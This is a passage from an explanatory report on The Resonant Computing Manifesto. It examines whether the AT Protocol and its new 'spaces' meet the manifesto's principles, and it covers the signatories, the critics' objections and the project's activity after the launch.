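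The last principle, Prosocial, requires technology to help people connect and coordinate, and to make them "better neighbors, collaborators, and stewards of shared spaces". The Plural principle also concerns shared spaces, but it addresses who controls them, and a network with a hundred independent owners could still be full of harassment. Komoroske had wanted the prosocial component partly to guard against the isolation that his other components would allow.

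The prosocial principle is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the dedicated principle. Suppose two neighbors each ask an AI assistant to arrange the use of a shared driveway. If each assistant works exclusively for its owner, both will push for the best times. A good neighbor sometimes gives way, and the assistants could too if their owners wanted that, but then the prosocial behavior would come from the owners.

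wesleyac asked which properties of a system would lead to the result that the principle describes. The drafters didn't name any, and this is the principle that a developer would find hardest to check.

### Does the AT Protocol deliver all five?

About a month after the launch, Masnick wrote an essay on Techdirt for developers who had asked how to build resonant software. For anything involving social identity, he told them to use the AT Protocol, the open protocol behind the social network Bluesky. He called it the only available system that delivers on the principles and claimed that it "delivers all five". Masnick disclosed that he was on Bluesky's board and that one of his papers had inspired the company. The manifesto's newsletter recommended the essay under the heading "Principles in practice".

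Most social networks keep people's posts and contacts in a company database, so anyone who leaves has to start again. The AT Protocol stores this data in a personal repository, which can be on Bluesky's servers, another host's or the person's own. Each account has a permanent identifier that doesn't depend on the host, and for most accounts a central directory records where the repository is. When someone moves, the directory entry changes and their followers' apps find the new address without the followers having to do anything.

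Masnick connects this to what the writer Cory Doctorow calls *enshittification*, in which a platform treats people worse once leaving has become hard. If people can take everything with them, a company that makes its service worse should lose users. The argument about incentives is sound, provided people can leave in practice.

According to Rob Ricci, who measures the network and commented under the Techdirt essay, about 99% of active accounts were on Bluesky's servers. Bluesky sometimes takes an account down at the server level, and its owner then cannot fetch the data from there. The protocol still allows people to move, but only if they already have a backup and their own *rotation keys*, which authorize changes to their identity. By Ricci's figures, about one in 30,000 active accounts on Bluesky's servers (0.0034%) had such keys in December 2025. Nearly everyone could therefore leave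 only while Bluesky cooperated. The possibility of leaving still puts some pressure on the company, because people can move before there is a dispute, but that pressure is weakest during a dispute, when they need it most.

The protocol does allow for independence. A group called Blacksky runs its own version of every layer, from storage to the app. A Swiss association is also taking control of the central directory from Bluesky, with one person from Bluesky on its board of five, according to session notes in FediForum's *AT Protocol* (2026).

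The relays, servers that collect everyone's public data and pass it to apps, could become a bottleneck. Masnick, evidently the writer of an unsigned reply, put the cost of running one at under $30 a month. Ricci noted that this price leaves out historical data and that costs will rise with traffic, so small operators could be unable to afford relays if the network succeeds. The protocol makes a plural network possible, but at the time of the essay most people were not using one.

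Masnick's case is strongest for adaptability. Different apps can read and write the same repository, so a new app can start with data that people already have. When the programmer Dan Abramov joined Tangled, a site for collaborating on code, it filled in his picture from his Bluesky profile without asking Bluesky. Masnick, who is not a professional programmer, built three tools in a couple of months, including a reader that combines posts from the protocol with ordinary web feeds.

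The same openness makes the protocol a poor fit for "private". As of August 2026, every post, follow, like and block on it was public by design, according to AT Protocol's *The Atproto Spaces Alpha is Live* (2026). Ricci pointed out that people had little control over context either. Bluesky users can limit who replies to or quotes their posts, but Bluesky's software enforces the limit, and another app can ignore it without breaking the protocol.

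In another reply, evidently his, Masnick agreed that the data was public. He said that "private" has several meanings, that he had argued against using the word in the manifesto and lost, and that what matters is who controls the data. But the control he describes is mostly the power to store data and move it. The principle also has people "determining how it's used", which they can't do much if anybody may read the data and show it anywhere. Making something public also doesn't settle every question about its use. Nissenbaum developed her theory partly to explain why people object when somebody compiles already public facts about them.

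The protocol's developers wrote in their spring roadmap, AT Protocol (2026), that they had first designed it for public conversation and needed new mechanisms for anything less visible. They released a test version of these mechanisms, called *spaces*, in August and a public beta on 1 December 2026. An account called the space authority controls which people and apps may enter a space. Members' records stay on their own hosts, and apps fetch them directly, without a relay. More than 1,300 hosts supported spaces within a day, according to AT Protocol's *The Spaces Public Beta is Now Live*.

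Spaces offer "access control not confidentiality", as the developers put it in August. The protocol does not encrypt the records, so everyone with access can read them, and presumably so can whoever runs the host. One of the designers, dholms, wrote a post explaining the decision not to build end-to-end encryption, which would have given the keys only to the people communicating. Spaces therefore come closer to the manifesto's current wording than to "full control", and fall well short of Komoroske's original component, under which only the person could see the data.

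They also implement only part of contextual integrity. A space limits who receives information, but any person or app with access can read everything in it, and access control cannot stop them from copying it elsewhere. In a group, the space authority admits new readers, possibly without an author's agreement. Komoroske proposed attaching rules to each piece of data to handle such cases.

Most people on Bluesky will not notice spaces immediately. The developer bnewbold.net (2026) wrote in *Atproto spaces alpha updates* on 21 November that the Bluesky app team was not planning a group or community feature for December. Masnick's claim about privacy was wrong when he made it, if privacy has its ordinary meaning. Eleven months later, the protocol is beginning to address this with spaces, though posts outside them remain public.

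Masnick treats the dedicated and private principles together, writing that they "come down to who controls your data". That leaves out whose interests an app serves. The protocol doesn't prevent an app from ranking posts to please advertisers, although people who dislike the ranking can use another. Bluesky's most popular feed algorithm at the time, For You, ran on the gaming PC of someone outside the company. Even when people can choose who ranks their feed, they may choose a feed that keeps them up too late.

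Masnick argues that the protocol serves the prosocial principle because people can form connections without fearing that a platform will later trap and exploit them. A Techdirt reader objected that the protocol continues the system of followers and influencers that helped ruin social media. Masnick replied that nothing in the protocol requires this. He is right, but a protocol that permits both good and bad communities doesn't ensure that they are prosocial.

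Spaces could also help here. Outside developers have used them to specify Atmosphere Groups, which keep a group together across apps. A cycling club could share photos in one app and plan rides in another, then leave either app without losing its members.

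## Who signed, what critics said and what followed

Anyone who agrees with the five principles can sign *The Resonant Computing Manifesto* online. The list had grown from the thirty-five supporters in Komoroske's October 2025 email to about 1,190 names by 3 June 2026.

### The signatories

Several signatories built the kind of computing the drafters admire. Alan Kay led a group at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto that developed much of the modern personal computer in the 1970s, and he wanted even children to be able to program it. David P. Reed helped design the internet's early protocols. Kent Beck was one of the seventeen programmers who wrote the *Agile Manifesto* of 2001, which changed the way many companies organize programming.

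The list also includes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Jonathan Zittrain. Lessig has argued since the 1990s that software regulates people much as law does. Zittrain has long defended technology that outsiders can build on without asking its maker, a position close to the manifesto's principle of adaptability. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, and the economist E. Glen Weyl also signed. Tang and Weyl wrote *Plurality*, a book on digital democracy, together.

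The founders who signed include Matt Mullenweg of WordPress, Yancey Strickler of Kickstarter and Jack Conte of Patreon, and the investors include Esther Dyson and Brad Burnham. The writers include Kevin Kelly, Hank Green and Eli Pariser. Pariser's signature is a little surprising, because his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* warned that personalized search results and feeds would hide opposing views from people, and the manifesto expects all computing to become hyper-personalized. He presumably agrees with the drafters that what matters is whom the personalization serves.

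In the WIRED profile, which Techdirt quotes, Levy wrote that "a few thousand signers" would at least show the industry's idealists that they were not alone. Levy set no deadline, but six months after the launch the list was well short of that number. It also contains slightly fewer people than names, because it includes two software projects, Peergos and dat-ecosystem, and repeats Bernhard Seefeld, who is already named as a drafter. A thousand names may still be enough to reassure idealists, but they are less useful to someone looking for allies at work. The site doesn't list employers, so a product manager at Meta couldn't tell from the list whether anyone else there had signed.

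In the manifesto, the signatories declare themselves "committed to building, funding, and championing" products and companies with the five principles at their core. The form, *Sign the Resonant Computing Manifesto*, requires only an email address, a display name and agreement to two terms. The name will be public, and "members of the rebel alliance" may contact signatories about getting involved. People can also add a web link, suggest ideas and explain why they care. The form has no question about what they are building, and signatories don't have to report back.

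Each signatory therefore decides what the commitment means. An investor who signed could turn down a profitable company because of it, or carry on as before. Masnick contrasted the manifesto with the ethics frameworks that companies sign and "promptly ignore", saying the drafters meant it as a starting point and would keep working on it. But a personal pledge that nobody checks is just as easy to ignore as a corporate one. Signatories who ignore it mostly risk some embarrassment if a colleague remembers that they signed.

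### A friendly welcome

Most of the early praise came from people who already knew the drafters or had similar hopes. Willison, who had helped write the manifesto, welcomed it on his blog as a positive framework for building personalized software. Tim O'Reilly, who had been urging the same values for years, told Levy, "I certainly subscribe to the principles". The conference organizer John Allsopp, who had hosted two of the drafters as speakers, recommended it in Conffab's *Resonant Computing Manifesto* (2025) and invited readers to sign. He wrote that people like him had come to the early web hoping it would connect people in uplifting ways, but that the past twenty years had gone rather differently.

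Green endorsed the manifesto less solemnly, promising on Bluesky to do resonant computing so hard that he would become "as prosocial as a god damned golden retriever". Komoroske reprinted this in the first Resonant Computing newsletter.

A hesitant reader wrote in a short blog post, *Resonant Computing*, that they liked much of the manifesto and looked forward to the end of growth-hacking, but worried about personalization and the models and data behind it. Warzel had a similar doubt, although he told the drafters on Galaxy Brain that the manifesto had given him an unfamiliar feeling of hope.

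### Complaints about the project

Critics most often complained that the manifesto is vague. A reader told Masnick on Techdirt that it had laudable goals but "no path toward achieving them". Another thought the principles "would not look out of place in something like an Apple conference", and wanted to see what would stop a resonant product from getting worse once people depended on it.

The Apple comparison is only partly right. Apple could announce that its products are private and dedicated, but it also decides which apps people may install on their phones, which is hard to reconcile with the plural principle. The principles rule some things out if people hold companies to the ordinary meaning of the words, but the drafters set no tests, so a company can choose its own meaning.

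The same reader raised a more difficult objection, that software of this kind already exists and tends to lose. The reader's examples were powerful tools that reward effort and understanding, but that people had left for easier ones. Programmers use GitHub instead of running their own servers for Git, which gives each of them a full copy of a project and needs no central site. Groups chat on Discord instead of IRC, an old protocol that anyone can host.

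Komoroske could reply that AI will remove much of the effort, since he expects nearly everybody to be able to make their own tools. That would make running a server easier. But people also chose GitHub and Discord because other people were there, and an LLM that writes good software doesn't change that. The AT Protocol has the same problem, with almost all its users on one company's servers.

The drafters wrote in the manifesto that they were "already building tooling and infrastructure", but did not say what it was, so the first readers had to take the claim on trust. Common Tools was still in stealth at the launch, according to Levy, so Komoroske had little he could show.

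#### Free software again?

Another Techdirt reader, who admitted to not having read the whole manifesto, said it seemed to duplicate the forty-year-old free software movement. The reader said the drafters had apparently never heard of that movement and might do better to join forces with the Free Software Foundation. Masnick replied that everyone involved was deeply familiar with the movement, as were many signatories. wesleyac complained similarly that people interested in malleable systems and digital gardening need a fancy new term every few years for the utopia they are about to build.

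Free software gives people the right to run, study, change and share a program. That overlaps with the adaptable principle and makes hidden agendas easier to find, but it doesn't cover everything the drafters care about. A company can run free software on its own servers and still keep a dossier on each customer, and a programmer could release an addictive video feed under a free license. The right to change source code also means little to people who can't program, the people the drafters hope AI will help.

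So the manifesto doesn't simply repeat free software, but it is weaker in one respect, because the resonant computing group has nothing like free software's enforceable license. Richard Stallman published the *GNU Manifesto* in 1985, and his movement later produced the GNU General Public License. Anyone who distributes a changed version of a program under that license has to pass on the source code on the same terms, and courts can enforce this. A third reader, who liked the principles, drew a different lesson from free software: "Being (and acting) right is not enough." That reader wanted resonant products to be easy, practical and as cool as possible.

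#### Who stands to gain

In the hostile post of 10 December 2025, gameboat predicts that the drafters will profit from decentralized AI apps, which the engineers among them will build, the venture capitalists will fund, and the group will eventually sell in a way that sends money to the rich of Silicon Valley. Besides the former Google employees and investors, gameboat counts among the drafters two people working on AI programming tools at GitHub, an employee of an AI art company, and someone who sold two AI startups and then drafted AI policy at the Defense Department.

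The post describes these people without naming them, but several of its claims match what the drafters have said openly. Komoroske's years at Google and his startup are public knowledge, as is Masnick's seat on Bluesky's board, and Weinberg described herself on Galaxy Brain as part of the world of "tech and startups and VC". One of gameboat's examples fits the prediction less well, since the drafter who runs the Center for Humane Technology works for a grant-funded nonprofit.

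The drafters' financial interest doesn't make them wrong. People who believe software should work differently often start companies to build it, and the manifesto openly commits its signatories to funding such companies. The interest matters more when someone judges whether a product is resonant. Masnick might have been too generous about the AT Protocol's privacy even without his board seat, but an outside judge would be more convincing.

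gameboat also mocks the signatories, picking out Mullenweg and an employee of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backed Facebook and OpenAI. With an open form, the drafters can hardly answer for everyone's conduct. But then the famous names on the list can't vouch for anything either, beyond the fact that those people liked the text. wesleyac ended on the same suspicion as gameboat, hoping the manifesto "at least helps you get the funding you're looking for".

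#### A manifesto without warmth

*On the resonant computing manifesto* (2025), an unsigned blog post of 12 December, says the manifesto lacks the soul it calls for in software. The writer felt empty after reading it, disliked the typeface, and found the design lifeless and the language corporate. The post contrasts it with the *Agile Manifesto*, whose authors said they were finding better ways to develop software "by doing it and helping others do it". The writer advises building something instead of writing manifestos, and cites Fizzy, a new product from the software company 37signals, as an example of "great human software".

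A Techdirt reader had the opposite complaint, that the text was "far too flowery and touchy-feely". These differences in taste matter because the drafters themselves appeal to taste. If people recognize resonance by how something makes them feel, one reader's sense of emptiness counts against the text, just as Allsopp's enthusiasm counts for it. Their disagreement also suggests that companies may have difficulty applying the idea, because two sincere people can feel opposite things about the same page. The contrast with the *Agile Manifesto* is fair for the sentence about doing, though Beck, who helped write that document, also signed this one.

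#### What it could do inside a company

Even if the manifesto doesn't fix the industry, and Komoroske expected it wouldn't, it can still help employees push back, as Masnick hoped. A designer who objects to an endless feed may have trouble explaining what is wrong with a product that people keep using. The word "hollow" gives the designer a way to describe the problem, and the list of signatories shows that others share the objection.

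The designer would still need to persuade a manager. On Galaxy Brain, Komoroske argued that product managers who asked whether something was resonant would make a better product and create more value for shareholders. This is likely true when customers pay for the product and would cancel if they regretted using it. It is less plausible for a service that sells advertising and competes for people's time. So the manifesto would be most useful to employees whose companies already have some reason to listen.

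### After the launch

The drafters planned to supply the missing detail in a second document, which was a sensible way to keep the manifesto short. It is an evolving list of theses about what resonant computing would require in practice and what it would cost. The drafters drew some theses from their own experience and hoped people across the industry would contribute others. The signing form has a box for suggestions. wesleyac went on to the theses looking for clear direction but found "yet more TED talk aphorisms with no substance".

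Komoroske (2026) sent the signatories two newsletters, on 12 March and 5 May, and did not mention the theses in either. As of June 2026, the manifesto's changelog recorded no substantive change since 18 November 2025, which was before the public launch. The drafters invited critiques, but the criticism that followed does not seem to have changed the text.

The newsletters were mainly about meeting people and finding examples. The first announced an evening of conversation and short talks in New York on 26 March, organized by Weinberg's investment firm ex/ante, the startup investor Betaworks and a group called Analogue. There, Aishwarya Khanduja of Analogue, who also helped draft the manifesto, announced the Resonant Computing Lab, which funds people who put the manifesto into practice. *Resonant Computing Event May 13 (SF)*, an issue of Resonant Computing Updates, invited builders to apply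 and patrons to contribute, but gave no sums and named no funded projects. It also announced an evening of casual demonstrations at a San Francisco art gallery on 13 May, organized by a community of interface designers and startup founders.

Both newsletters have a section called "Principles in practice", which goes some way toward answering the complaint about examples:

- *Daylight* makes a computer. The essay that Komoroske recommended argues that a hardware company can earn its margin on the device, which gives it time to prove that good defaults can win.
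- *DFOS*, from Strickler's company Metalabel, is community software with fewer notifications and no algorithmic optimization.
- *Relational Tech* is a collective that makes tools "by, with, and for neighbors", and values them by the relationships they strengthen.
- *Imbue* builds tools with which people can create and control their own AI software. Its chief executive, Kanjun Qiu, and its head of policy, Matt Boulos, both signed the manifesto.

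These are better answers than anything in the manifesto. Daylight has a business model that doesn't depend on attention, and DFOS limits engagement directly, which none of the five principles requires. Relational Tech suggests what a prosocial product might look like, although the strength of neighbors' relationships is much harder to measure than the time they spend on an app. But Komoroske chose these projects because they fit the principles. Their inclusion doesn't show that the manifesto caused anyone to build them, or that they work as described.

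Coverage after the launch was friendly and came largely from a few outlets. Komoroske discussed the manifesto on Techdirt's podcast the week it launched and later on Revolution.Social. The March newsletter recommended The Atlantic's "Can We Save the Internet?", which, judging by the excerpt in Briefly's *can we save the internet*, is the Galaxy Brain conversation under another title. Techdirt then released the same conversation on its own podcast. In a Techdirt post a month after the launch, Masnick called the response "gratifying" and wrote that people were hungry for an alternative.

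In the autumn of 2026, O'Reilly released the live conversation about Common Fabric. The publisher advertised the event as *Can We Build More-Human Technology?*, with open systems among its subjects. Tim O'Reilly was an early signatory, so the event was more a sign of continued interest among allies than of the idea reaching new people.

No product, company policy or law is known to cite the manifesto as its basis, although the Resonant Computing Lab takes its name from it. The lack of a law is unsurprising, because the drafters addressed people who build and fund software and did not ask for legislation. A Bluesky user whose comment Warzel read to the drafters thought this was the basic mistake, since "power determines which values take hold". The lack of a company policy matters more for Masnick's plan, which depends on employees changing what their companies do. Some may have tried privately,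 but no company has publicly attributed a product change to the manifesto.
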